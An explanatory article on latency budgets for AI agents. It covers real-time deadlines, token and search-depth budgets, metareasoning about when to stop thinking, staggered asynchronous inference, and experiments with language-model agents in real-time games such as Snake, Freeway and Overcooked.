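# Latency budgets and how far deployed AI agents can plan

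## What is a latency budget, and how does it limit planning?

A latency budget is the longest time a system may take between an observation and the action based on it. Robots, cars, trading programs and voice assistants work under latency budgets. Sensing, communication and movement use part of this time. The time left for computation limits how far ahead an AI agent (a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions) can plan before it has to act.

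A safe move can become fatal if a model takes too long to choose it. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play the computer game Snake, in which the player steers a growing snake around a board. The game advanced by one step, or tick, every 667 milliseconds (ms), even while a model was deciding. At tick 201, a model observed the board and chose to turn left, which was safe at that moment. Its answer took 824 ms. By then the snake had moved down, and the left turn led into a deadly obstacle, which the snake hit at tick 203. The same turn would have been safe if the game had paused until the model answered.

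Two different delays are at work here. Response latency is the time from the observation to the model's answer. Action age is the time from the observation to the moment the chosen action takes effect. In symbols, with t for the time of each event:

response latency = t(answer) − t(observation)

action age = t(action takes effect) − t(observation)

Action age can be the longer of the two because an answer that is ready in the middle of a tick has to wait for the next tick. If the model observed the board at the start of a tick, its 824 ms answer took effect only after two full ticks, at 1,334 ms. By then the observation was stale, meaning it no longer described the board. Meanwhile, the snake had kept moving under a default action, which is what a system does when no new decision has arrived. In this game, the default was to continue as before.

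### Hard and soft deadlines

Engineers worked with deadlines long before language models existed, and their terms apply here too. *Real Time Concepts and Terms*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, gives the example of a furnace controller that reads temperature sensors every 100 ms and recomputes the flow of fuel, air and coolant. Each computation might have a deadline of 100 ms, meaning that it must finish within 100 ms of the moment it could start.

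A deadline is hard if a late result is a failure, and soft if a late result only loses value. RPTU's *About Real-time*, a German university's introduction to the field, lists the controllers of aircraft and nuclear power plants among the hard cases, because one missed deadline may be catastrophic. A telephone exchange has a soft deadline. According to T. P. Baker's Florida State University notes, it should connect 95% of calls within 10 seconds and 99.95% within 20. Baker calls a deadline hard if missing it would be bad enough to justify the cost of prevention, so the distinction depends partly on money.

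Whether an agent can reliably meet a hard deadline depends on its worst-case delay, not its average. RPTU compares this to crossing a river on foot, where safety depends on the deepest point. The gap between average and worst case can be wide in language-model agents. *JevSpawn* (2026) describes an agent that plays puzzles such as 2048, a sliding-tile game. With up to 108 rounds per game and no deadline, a game took 465 seconds on average, but the slowest 1% took 612 seconds or more. In the same experiments, a deadline reversed the benefit of extra rounds. Without one, raising the limit from 36 to 108 rounds increased the average score from 315 to 1,102. With a 300-second deadline and a score of zero for late games, 85% of the 108-round games ran out of time and the average score fell to 125.

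RPTU holds that a hard deadline requires proof, before deployment, that the system will always meet it. Such proofs are difficult for language models because the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) they generate varies from one answer to the next. Their input varies too. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) points out that an agent's record of past observations, failures and messages grows during a task, which makes each new round of planning slower and less predictable. Iqbal (2026), in *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, therefore leaves the model's thinking time unbounded and has a clock on the simulated robot trigger the brakes at the deadline, whether or not the model has answered.

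### Dividing up 100 milliseconds

A latency budget has to cover four things. Sensors need time to capture and process an observation. Data may have to cross a network. The agent has to compute its choice, and motors or other equipment then have to carry it out (engineers call this actuation). Computation gets what the others leave:

time for computation = budget − sensing − network − actuation

A robot that runs its model on board spends none of its latency budget on the network. If the budget is 100 ms and sensing and actuation take 40 ms, the model has 60 ms. A language model that writes 100 tokens per second produces 6 tokens in that time, which is enough to name an action. At 2,000 tokens per second, it produces 120, which is enough for a few sentences of reasoning before naming the action.

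Huang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, turn this sum into a rule for robots that think about the next movement during the current one:

token budget = α × ((movement time − overhead) × tokens per second − tokens reserved for the answer)

During a 4-second movement, a model that writes 150 tokens per second can produce 600 tokens, or about 540 after the deductions. The factor α ranges from 0.5 for easy steps to 2 for critical ones. At α = 2, the model would keep writing for more than 3 seconds after the movement ended, while the robot stood idle. PACE instructs the model to act immediately if the budget is below 100 tokens, and suggests planning several steps if it is between 300 and 600.

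The token sum leaves out the time a model needs to process its input before it generates anything. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, also compute time as the number of tokens multiplied by the time per token, and treat the input processing time as negligible for long outputs. It is not negligible for an output of six tokens. In early November 2026, the shortest wait for a first token on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares more than 250 models, was 0.43 seconds, more than four times the robot's whole budget. An agent with 100 ms to act therefore cannot use any of the services measured there for its moment-to-moment decisions, however fast they generate tokens after the first.

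The four parts of the budget also compete with one another. On the robot computer that Iqbal tested, a small language model generated 10 tokens per second when the machine was otherwise idle, and 5.9 when the machine was also processing 30 camera frames per second. Network time adds up because many agents call outside tools, such as databases, in the middle of a task. According to *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026), when an agent takes its steps one after another, the total delay is the sum of model time and network time over every step. An agent that makes five calls therefore waits for five round trips.

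### How deep a search can go

Not all planning is written reasoning. A tree search simulates each possible action, then each possible action after that, and so on. If every step offers b options (the branching factor), looking d steps ahead produces about b^d situations, or nodes. A search with time for N nodes therefore reaches a depth of

d = log N / log b

Suppose the robot's computer examines one million nodes per second and each step offers 30 options, roughly the number of legal moves in a chess position. In 60 ms it can examine 60,000 nodes, enough to plan about 3.2 steps ahead (log 60,000 / log 30). With ten times as long, it can examine 600,000 nodes but plan only 3.9 steps ahead, because each extra step multiplies the search time by 30.

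Narrowing the options helps far more than adding time. If a trained network kept only the three most promising actions at each step, the same 60,000 nodes would reach 10 steps. However, the search would miss any good action that the network discarded. In two-player games, alpha-beta pruning avoids this risk by skipping only branches that cannot affect the final choice. With ideal move ordering, it doubles the depth, here to about 6.5 steps.

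A planner can search far fewer than a million nodes per second when each simulated step is slow. *Learning-Guided Planning in Large Dynamic Action Spaces* (2026) describes a search for mobile charging, in which one charger serves many devices. Each simulated step takes about 20 ms, so a 60 ms budget would allow only three. The full search uses 2,048 steps, or about 41 seconds per decision. Cutting it to 128 steps, or under 3 seconds, did not measurably worsen performance, so most of the search time was apparently wasted, though the sample was only ten.

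### Planners and learned reflexes

A planner uses search, simulation or written reasoning to compute the consequences of possible actions before it chooses one. A learned reflex is a trained mapping from observation to action that runs in a short, fixed amount of computation. Because the amount is fixed, the worst-case running time is close to the average, and a hard deadline requires that predictability as much as it requires speed.

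A search that relies on a trained network to discard options lies between these extremes, as does a language model that writes 50 tokens before it acts. Where a system falls in this range also depends on its latency budget. Wen and colleagues divide their agents into "reactive" ones, which must answer within one step of the game, and "planning" ones, which may think across several steps. Their games advance once for every 4,000 to 32,000 tokens that the model writes, so a reactive agent can use 4,000 tokens or more per action. At 100 tokens per second, 4,000 tokens take 40 seconds, which would be very slow planning for a robot that has only 60 ms available.

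### What faster computation changes

A higher token rate moves an agent along this range without changing its deadline. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in early November 2026, most of the highest-ranked models generated between about 50 and 140 tokens per second, and the fastest model overall, Celeris-1, generated 1,581. Specialised chips can also speed up large models. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) reports up to 750 tokens per second for an OpenAI model on hardware from the chip maker Cerebras. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) reports a measured 2.15 ms per token for a small model that fits on one machine, using a current data-centre processor. The table converts these rates into tokens per 60 ms, excluding the wait for the first token.

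| Model and setting | Tokens per second | Tokens in 60 ms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, robot computer busy with perception | 5.9 | 0.4 | Iqbal |
| Qwen3-4B, robot computer otherwise idle | 10 | 0.6 | Iqbal |
| GPT-6 Astra (medium) | 51 | 3 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 94 | 6 | Artificial Analysis |
| Qwen3-1.7B, data-centre processor, one user | 465 | 28 | Manohararajah and Thangarasa |
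| GPT-5.6 Sol, Cerebras chips | up to 750 | 45 | Er |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 95 | Artificial Analysis |

Operators often trade off speed for each user against total output. When Manohararajah and Thangarasa let sixteen users share the same processor, its total output rose from 445 to 2,346 tokens per second, but each user had to wait longer, at 6.35 ms per token. An agent with a 60 ms budget would get 9 tokens from the shared processor, compared with 28 if it had the processor to itself.

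Several techniques raise the rate for a single user. Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The processor must fetch those numbers, often gigabytes of them, from memory for every token, so using fewer bits reduces the data it has to move. Quantisation cannot remove the software's fixed overhead, which Manohararajah and Thangarasa put at more than a millisecond per token however small the model is.

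In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and a large model checks them all in one pass and keeps the ones it accepts. Manohararajah and Thangarasa found speed-ups of up to 6.6 times for one user in simulations with a drafting chip that the company behind their paper has designed but not yet built. Kong (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, found that the gains often shrink as more requests arrive, so a designer who tests on a lightly loaded server may overestimate the budget.

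Generating text in parallel can increase speed further. An ordinary language model writes one token per pass. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that start from masked or random text and refine many positions at once, which lets them write thousands of tokens per second. Tokens from the same pass may not fit together ("she sell" instead of "she sells"), so the fast versions need ways to revise what they have written. These models may also be slow to start, because, as *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) notes, they need several rounds of refinement before any text is readable. This is a drawback when the first response has to be quick. Mercury 2.5, whose predecessor is among the commercial diffusion models listed by Kuleshov and colleagues, writes 1,178 tokens per second on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, but only after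 a wait of 3.62 seconds. Thinking before the answer may account for part of that wait.

All of these methods increase the amount of computation per second, but they don't change the deadline, the 40 ms for sensors and motors, or the delay due to distance. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away takes at least 10 ms, however fast its processors are.

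### When each step depends on the last

Adding processors is the usual way to get more computation per second, but it helps least with sequential reasoning, which is the kind a planner needs. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with Sudoku in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. Ten helpers can finish an easy puzzle sooner than one because many blanks can be filled independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others, so the helpers have to wait for one another. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence, adding processors can make the whole task at most 1/s times faster. If half of the work is sequential, the maximum speedup is a factor of two.

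Steps in written reasoning often depend on earlier steps. *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* (2026) measured this dependence in a collection of worked mathematics by checking how much better a model predicts a step when given the earlier steps. The dependence was strong and grew towards the end of the solutions, which helps explain why splitting up an answer gives modest gains in speed. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) describes a model that divides its answer into independent chunks and then writes them in parallel. It ran 1.27 to 1.81 times as fast as ordinary generation, with a quality loss of 0.87% to 5.4%.

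Tree search is much easier to split up, since different processors can explore different branches. But the added depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of processors, so with 30 options per step, a thousand processors working in perfect parallel add only two steps.

Liu and colleagues concede that their argument concerns the general case. Many of the problems an agent meets in practice may have a parallel solution, or an approximate one that is good enough. An agent with 60 ms often has time only for the approximate solution.

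### Where deadlines come from

Some deadlines come from physics. RPTU points out that gravity can't be reduced to suit a slow computer. In Iqbal's simulated building, the deadline comes from people walking down a corridor. The robot's controller looks at most ten seconds ahead and calculates the last moment it can start braking without coming too close to anyone. A 256-token answer took about 26 seconds on the robot's computer, so the robot generally had to brake before the answer arrived. Physical deadlines tend to be hard, but a designer can often move them. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 3 metres in 100 ms, but at half that speed it takes 200 ms. Slowing down gives the car more time to plan, but it arrives later.

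Other deadlines come from human patience. People waiting for a telephone connection or a voice assistant's reply give up at different times, and each additional second loses a few more of them. These deadlines are soft, so designers state them as percentages, as with the telephone exchange. The system can also make a wait more bearable, for example by telling the caller that it is working on an answer, but a message can't extend a deadline set by a pedestrian's movement.

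Competitors also set deadlines. If two trading programs detect the same opportunity, the slower one may miss it, so each program's deadline is the other's response time. Neither firm knows its rival's response time in advance, and that time falls whenever the rival buys better equipment. Faster chips let a robot compute more between two steps of a pedestrian, but if both trading firms buy chips that are twice as fast, each program has half as long to decide and can compute no more than before.

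## When is more thinking worth the delay?

An agent should keep planning only while the expected improvement in its decision is worth more than the delay, so it should sometimes act before its latency budget runs out. AI researchers began studying this trade-off in the 1980s, mostly for search programs and hypothetical robots. More recent work extends the analysis to neural networks in real-time games.

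### Algorithms with an answer always ready

Some planners return nothing until they finish, so stopping one early wastes all its work. An anytime algorithm has an answer ready whenever it stops, and the answer improves the longer it runs. Dean and Boddy (1988) coined the term in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, using the example of a robot beside a conveyor belt. The robot has to classify each object after it emerges from behind a partition and before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses its image of an object, the more likely it is to be right. The time available varies, because objects arrive at irregular intervals and the belt may speed up.

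A performance profile describes how the expected quality of an answer changes with computing time. With a one-shot profile, the answer is worth nothing before a certain time and gets no better after it. A program with this profile works well if the available time hardly varies, because its designer can make it finish just before the usual deadline. With a diminishing-returns profile, each extra second improves the answer less than the one before. Tree search often has this profile, because extra time adds little depth.

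Dean and Boddy also show how a robot should divide its time among several objects that await a decision when thinking about each one brings diminishing returns. The robot gives each small slice of time to the object whose quality curve is currently steepest. An object it has barely examined will usually gain more from the next slice than one it has already studied for a second. The method assumes that the decisions don't affect one another and that switching between them takes almost no time.

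### Where the two slopes meet

Suppose a robot is choosing how to grip an object. The quality of its choice after t seconds of computation, on a scale up to 100 points, is

quality = 100 × (1 − e^(−t/2))

where e is about 2.718. Each second of delay costs 10 points, so the net value is quality − 10t. The slope of the quality curve, 50 × e^(−t/2), gives the rate at which further thinking improves the choice.

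| Thinking time (seconds) | Quality | Cost of delay | Net value | Quality gained per further second (slope) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 10 | 29 | 30 |
| 2 | 63 | 20 | 43 | 18 |
| 3.2 | 80 | 32 | 48 | 10 |
| 5 | 92 | 50 | 42 | 4 |
| 10 | 99 | 100 | −1 | 0.3 |

The robot should stop thinking after 3.2 seconds, when the quality of its choice is rising by only 10 points per second, the same rate at which delay subtracts points. It should then act on a choice worth 80 points, even though more thinking could raise that to 99. If delay subtracted 20 points per second, the robot should stop after 1.8 seconds. At 50 points per second or more, it should act immediately on whatever answer it has.

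Doubling the computer's speed can either shorten or lengthen the time the robot should spend thinking. With a delay penalty of 10 points per second, the robot would think for 2.3 seconds instead of 3.2. At 40 points per second, it would think for 0.9 seconds instead of 0.4, because the faster computer improves the choice quickly enough to justify the longer delay. In both cases, the faster computer does more computation before the robot acts.

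Sometimes the only harm from delay is lost time. Dean and Boddy consider a robot that must minimise the total time it spends thinking and acting. It should keep planning as long as one more second of thought shortens the action by more than a second.

### What one more computation is worth

An agent rarely knows its performance profile exactly, so it has to estimate what the next piece of computation is worth. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a rule for this in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*:

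value of a computation = expected value of the action chosen after it − expected value of the action the agent would choose now − cost of the time it takes

The agent keeps computing as long as some available computation has a positive value, and then acts. In *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a chapter summary, Liu (1999) describes computing as pointless when the loss from delay exceeds the gain or when the result can't make a difference.

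Suppose a robot expects 10 points from the left path and 8 from the right. A short simulation will show whether the right path is worth 14 points or 2, which are equally likely. If the result is 14, the robot goes right, and if it is 2, the robot goes left for 10. The simulation raises the expected score from 10 to 12, so it is worth running if the delay lowers the score by less than 2 points. If the only possible results were 9 and 7, the robot would go left in either case, so even a perfectly accurate simulation would not raise its expected score.

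In the board game Othello, a program that chose its computations this way clearly beat an alpha-beta search while examining significantly fewer positions (Russell and Wefald, 1989, *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*). Both programs used the same function to evaluate positions, so the advantage came from choosing which ones to examine.

Their method valued each computation as if the agent would act immediately after it, a shortcut called the single-step assumption. Russell and Wefald showed that this assumption fails in general. In the example above, suppose each simulation could raise the estimate for the right path by at most 1.5 points. No single simulation could raise it from 8 to above 10, so each would appear worthless, although two together might change the decision.

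### Why deciding how long to think takes time

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation, and the world can change while the agent does it. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin et al., 2015) gives the example of a drone that gravity pulls down while it plans. In the paper's model, the agent chooses at every step between thinking and taking the action its planner currently recommends. Each option carries a penalty, and the state of the world can change during either.

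Lin and colleagues prove that finding the best schedule of thinking and acting is at most polynomially harder than the original planning problem, meaning that the extra work grows no faster than some fixed power of the original work. Even so, they consider an exact solution impractical. The agent would have to divide its time between planning and deciding how long to plan, but choosing that division would also take time, and so on without end. The agent might also have to run its planner to completion to find out whether running it was worthwhile.

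Approximate methods avoid this regress by estimating only the benefit of the next thinking step. Lin and colleagues use a planner that keeps upper and lower bounds on the cost of reaching the goal, and they predict how the next thinking step will change those bounds. Their method repeats the estimate at every step, so the agent can act now and still think later. It did best in tests where choosing well between thinking and acting could make a large difference.

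Even limited versions of the problem can be hard. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) studies an agent that has time for only a few computations or observations to work out what state the world is in. Choosing the best ones is NP-hard under a natural restriction, so no known method is fast in every case. Without the restriction, it is PSPACE-hard, which is probably harder still.

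*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) points out that a chess program can be certain to choose the right move and still take 10^50 times too long. Asking the program to find the ideal amount of computation for each move doesn't help, because that is often harder than choosing the move. The paper therefore shifts the problem from the agent to its designer, whose goal is a bounded-optimal agent, meaning one whose hardware can run no other program that would do better in its environment.

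This standard applies to the program as a whole, so the designer can work out in advance how long the agent should think in different situations. Russell and Subramanian construct provably bounded-optimal programs for simple machines and illustrate them with an automated mail-sorting facility. But a program that is optimal for one machine and workload may be a poor choice for another. Training a language model to choose when to stop thinking also does part of this work before deployment.

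### Committing after a fixed look-ahead

A designer can also limit how much the agent thinks before acting by fixing how far it looks ahead. Korf (1987), in *Real-Time Heuristic Search*, observed that existing search algorithms could not make a move until they had found an entire solution. His algorithm, Real-Time-A*, searches a fixed number of moves ahead. For each position at the edge of the search, it adds the cost of getting there to an estimate of the remaining cost. It then makes one move towards the position with the lowest total and searches again.

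A program that looks so few moves ahead could easily go round in circles. To prevent this, Real-Time-A* stores an estimate, for each position it leaves, of how many moves it would take to solve the puzzle by going back and taking the next-best route. Each trip around a loop raises these estimates until a way out looks shorter.

Korf tested the algorithm on puzzles in which the player slides numbered tiles around a square frame. The averages in the table come from his 1988 paper of the same title and cover a thousand starting positions.

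| Puzzle | Moves searched ahead | Positions examined per move | Moves to solve | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tiles | 10 | 92 | 42 | 21 |
| 15 tiles | 22 | 2,622 | 106 | 53 |
| 24 tiles | 25 | 4,057 | about 400 | about 100 (estimate) |

The solutions were two to four times as long as the shortest ones, but the program found them within seconds or tens of seconds. Nobody had previously reported solving the 24-tile puzzle by this kind of search.

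Korf proved that Real-Time-A* always reaches the goal if the number of positions is finite, every move has a positive cost and the goal is reachable from every position. Sliding puzzles meet the last condition because the player can undo any move. A robot can't undo driving off a ledge, and a search that stops one step short of the ledge won't detect the danger. The tiles also don't move while the program searches, so these experiments show how much a short look-ahead hurts performance but not how much acting on stale information does.

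Korf's program commits to one move at a time. *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* (2015) notes that later algorithms commit to the whole path to the edge of what they have searched, and explores letting the program choose between these extremes as it runs. A longer commitment gives an agent more time to plan the next stretch while it moves, but the later steps depend on older observations.

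### Losses when the world keeps moving

The gripping example applied a constant penalty for each second of delay. In a real-time environment, the penalty depends on what happens during that second. Dean and Boddy had already noted that an answer can lose value with further thinking because the observations behind it go out of date. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2024) expresses this loss mathematically for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

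They compare the agent with an ideal one that takes the best action at every step of the environment. The reward that the agent misses is its regret, which has three parts:

regret = learning loss + inaction loss + delay loss

Learning loss comes from trying actions before the agent knows which are good. Inaction loss comes from steps where the default action controls the system. Delay loss comes from actions that the agent chose for a situation that has since changed.

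In simplified notation, the formulas use these quantities:

- T is the total time that has passed.
- s is the average length of one environment step.
- g is the average gap between two of the agent's actions.
- n is the number of environment steps that pass during one computation, rounded up.
- p is a measure of predictability. For every combination of situation and action, take the probability of the most likely next situation; p is the lowest of these probabilities.

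In the worst case, and leaving out constant factors, the losses are:

learning loss: at least √(T/g)

inaction loss: (T/g) × (g − s)/s

delay loss: at least (T/g) × the average of (1 − p^n)

T/g is the number of decisions. Learning loss can grow as slowly as the square root of that number, so the loss per decision can shrink towards zero as the agent gains experience. Inaction and delay losses grow in proportion to the number of decisions, so they continue after the agent has learned everything it can. The delay formula takes an average because n can vary from one computation to the next.

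Riemer and colleagues derive the delay formula from an imaginary environment with many states arranged in a ring. At each step, the environment stays in the same state with probability p and otherwise moves to the next. The agent earns one point if its action matches the current state. If its information is n steps old, the state is unchanged with probability p^n, and otherwise the action earns nothing.

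If the environment advances every 50 ms and a computation takes 500 ms, n is 10. With p at 0.99, the delay term is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 0.10, and the agent loses about a tenth of the reward from each decision. With p at 0.9, the term is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65. An agent that computes one action at a time also has (500 − 50)/50 = 9 default steps for every decision.

### Filling the gaps with parallel computations

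The agent can fill those nine steps by running several computations in parallel. It starts a new one every 50 ms, each from the latest observation. Once the first has finished, an action is ready at every step. Ten computations must run at once, because the number required is the computation time divided by the step time.

The starting times have to be staggered, because ten computations that began together would finish together, and nine of the answers would be wasted. Riemer and colleagues offer two ways to keep the answers evenly spaced when computation times vary. One delays every answer until the longest computation time so far has passed, which makes the intervals regular. The other sets the spacing from the average time, which requires fewer processors but makes the intervals less regular.

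In the ring environment, an agent can earn at most 1,200 points per minute. The table shows the average score of an agent that has finished learning, if the default action earns nothing.

| Arrangement | Agent's actions per minute | Default steps per minute | Points if p = 0.99 | Points if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One computation at a time | 120 | 1,080 | 109 | 42 |
| Ten staggered computations | 1,200 | 0 | 1,085 | 418 |

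Staggering multiplies the score by ten in both cases. But each action still depends on an observation from 500 ms earlier, so when p is 0.9 the agent gets only 35% of the available points. Adding an eleventh processor wouldn't raise the score. The agent can also fill the gaps by outputting a short sequence of future movements at once, known as an action chunk, but this doesn't make the observation any newer.

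### What happened on the Game Boy

Riemer and colleagues tested staggering on a simulated Game Boy running at its normal speed of about 60 frames per second. When the agent had no action ready, it pressed nothing. With one computation at a time, a network of 1 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) acted once every 5 frames. A network of 10 million parameters acted every 8 frames, and one of 100 million every 70 frames, or 1.2 seconds. The largest, with 1 billion, had a delay of 596 frames, or about 10 seconds.

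In *Pokémon Blue*, a game that mostly waits for the player, the agents had to win 295 battles in one test and catch 93 creatures in another. At 100 million parameters, the staggered agent progressed faster than agents that computed one action at a time. It made about the same progress per button press, so its advantage came from pressing buttons more often. Smaller networks gained less from staggering, partly because the game can take up to 17 frames to respond to a button press.

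In *Tetris*, blocks keep falling while the agent computes its next move. Agents that computed one action at a time did no better than random play, even with the delay of the 1-million-parameter network. The staggered agents scored much higher, including those with the delay of the largest network. However, every *Tetris* agent used a small network, to which the researchers added the delay of a larger one. This isolates the effect of delay but doesn't show that a larger network would have played better.

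All of these agents played *Pokémon* and *Tetris* well below human level. Riemer and colleagues expect delay to harm more skilful play more. A beginner who drops blocks roughly where they fit may lose little by acting on an outdated view of the board, whereas an expert's precise placement depends on the board's current state.

Two Atari games show how much the environment affects agents' ability to cope with delay. In *Krull*, which is fairly predictable, staggered agents beat the human benchmark despite significant delays. In *Boxing*, where the opponent moves unpredictably, they struggled to reach human level even with a delay of three frames, or 50 ms.

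### In what sense the limit is hard

Given enough processors, an agent can act at every step however long each computation takes. Its performance is then limited by how well it can predict what will happen while it computes. In the ring environment, an agent that can accept a 10% delay loss has time for about 105 steps of computation if p is 0.999, 10 steps if p is 0.99, and 1 step if p is 0.9. With 50 ms steps, these are about 5 seconds, half a second and 50 ms. If the chance of a surprise at each step is ten times as high, the agent has about a tenth of the time to think.

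If p is 1, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the delay loss in the formula disappears. An agent can then choose an action for the situation that will exist when its computation ends. The fatal turn in Pan and colleagues' Snake game could have been avoided this way, because the snake's forward movement while the model computed was completely predictable.

This is harder when an agent runs several computations at once, because the situation when one finishes also depends on actions that earlier computations haven't yet produced. Anokin, Rishav and colleagues (2025) point out in *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* that these actions change as the agent learns, which can make learning unstable even in a predictable environment. They deal with this by giving the network a record of its recent actions.

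Anokin and colleagues also shorten the delay itself. A neural network processes an observation one layer at a time, so if each layer takes 50 ms, ten layers take 500 ms. Their method adds shortcuts so that the newest observation passes through only one layer, while older observations pass through more. In a maze, for instance, the network can work out a route from older images, because the walls don't move, and use the latest image to find its current position. In the ring environment with p at 0.9, reducing the delay from ten steps to one would lower the minimum loss per decision from 0.65 to 0.10.

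In many of their simulated robots and simple games, this design performed about as well as a network with no delay, as long as each layer was fast enough. But one layer can do only simple processing, so the agent's response to the newest information is close to a learned reflex. Robots with large models face a similar choice. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists stale observations among the problems that arise when a robot keeps moving while its model computes. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) uses a small, fast network to adjust what the large model does, based on a more recent observation.

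Riemer and colleagues' formulas describe worst cases, so they don't predict how much a particular robot or trading program will lose. Because p is the lowest probability anywhere in the environment, a single unpredictable situation lowers it, even if the agent never encounters that situation. The basic formula also counts every change as harmful, while their tighter version counts only changes that alter the best action. If a pedestrian steps back from the kerb while a car is already braking for a red light, the car's observation is out of date, but braking is still right.

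The worst case for inaction likewise assumes that the default action is always bad. Pressing no buttons in *Pokémon* only wastes time, but in *Tetris* it can lose the game. Riemer and colleagues suggest that designers could improve the default, for example by training a small, fast model to act safely until the larger one has an answer.

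## What happens to language-model agents when the world does not wait?

Language-model agents that play well when a game pauses for them to think score much lower when it keeps running. Two experiments show this by changing the speed of the clock while keeping the games, rules and goals the same. Wen and colleagues measured time in tokens and gave their agents several minutes per move. Pan and colleagues used real seconds, in games that often advanced within a fraction of a second.

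### Three games with a token clock

Wen and colleagues' Real-Time Reasoning Gym contains three games. In *Freeway*, the agent crosses eight lanes of traffic and returns to the start if a car hits it. In *Snake*, food appears and disappears, and the snake grows each time it eats, so a greedy route can leave it trapped by its own body. In *Overcooked*, the agent makes soup in a shared kitchen with a scripted partner. Each game lasts at most 100 steps.

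A step lasts 32,000 tokens at the lowest time pressure and 4,000 at the highest. The default action in *Freeway* and *Snake* is to keep moving in the same direction, and in *Overcooked* it is to stand still. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best result in any run. Each agent played 32 times per setting, with four attempts at each of eight versions of the game.

The reactive agent had to choose an action within every step. It used DeepSeek-V3, a model that answers without long reasoning. With 8,000 tokens per step, its average score fell from 0.89 in the easy games to 0.15 in the hard ones, which had more obstacles or required longer routes. The agent did worse because it didn't look far enough ahead, not because it ran out of time, since 8,000 tokens were enough to finish its answers. In one game of *Snake*, it went for the nearest food and was trapped three steps later.

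The planning agent used DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, and could think for several steps before producing a list of moves. Its score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as time pressure rose. The table shows each agent's average score over the three games at medium difficulty. It also includes a third agent, AgileThinker, which combines the two models.

| Tokens per game step | Reactive agent | Planning agent | AgileThinker |
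|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Most of the planning agent's decline came between 16,000 and 8,000 tokens per step, or about 13 and 6 minutes at the speed Wen and colleagues measured for DeepSeek's service. In one game of *Snake*, the agent hit a wall because it had planned its route from an old observation, and the snake had since moved forward.

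### How AgileThinker shares the time

In AgileThinker, a fast model, V3, acts continuously while a slower one, R1, plans without interruption and sends it guidance. Towards the end of each step, V3 receives the latest observation and whatever R1 has written so far, then chooses a move. If a step lasts 8,000 tokens and V3 has a budget of 2,000, V3 starts once R1 has had time to generate 6,000 tokens in that step. V3's instructions include a warning that R1's guidance may be out of date and needn't be followed.

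With a budget of only 500 tokens, V3 couldn't make proper use of R1's reasoning. With a very large budget, it started early, finished early and missed what R1 wrote afterwards. The best budget was about 5,000 tokens in *Freeway* and 2,000 in the other two games, close to the most V3 would write without a limit.

AgileThinker's score fell much less than that of either model alone, from 0.88 to 0.50 as the games became harder and from 0.90 to 0.58 as time pressure rose. Little of this advantage came from the extra computation of running two models at once. When the researchers made the models take turns, so that together they generated no more tokens than a single model, AgileThinker's average score at 8,000 tokens per step fell only from 0.77 to 0.72.

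AgileThinker did not always score highest. In *Snake*, the planning agent beat it 0.96 to 0.83 at the slowest clock, and the reactive agent beat it 0.48 to 0.42 at the fastest. When Wen and colleagues tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on the hard games with 4,000 tokens per step, the reactive version averaged 0.42 and AgileThinker 0.39. The second thread therefore seems to help most when the planner has time to write something useful but not to finish.

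The results may also depend on how the models were trained. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a version of AgileThinker built on a small model trained only in paused games performed far worse than agents trained under time limits.

### Why cutting off the reasoning did badly

Budget forcing, a simpler way to meet a deadline, lets R1 reason until its budget runs out and then stops it. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, this agent averaged 0.01, compared with 0.39 for V3. R1 usually names its move at the end of its reasoning, so if it is stopped midway, there is usually no move to use and the agent takes the default action. Doubling the limit to 8,000 tokens raised the average to about 0.29, still below V3.

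R1's reasoning is thus not an anytime algorithm. AgileThinker comes closer to one, because V3 can turn R1's unfinished reasoning into a move.

Telling a model its budget in advance didn't solve the problem either. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash has a setting that limits its thinking tokens, but the model often exceeded the limit. In *Freeway* at medium difficulty, it scored 0.93 with 32,000 tokens per step and 0 with 4,000. With thinking switched off, it scored 0.12 at every speed.

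Wen and colleagues also had R1 write a short program to choose the moves. In *Freeway*, the programs did very well at the two slower clocks, scoring about 0.95, because a standard search can find a path through the traffic. In *Snake*, they never averaged more than 0.23. One looked only five moves ahead, too few to detect many of the traps.

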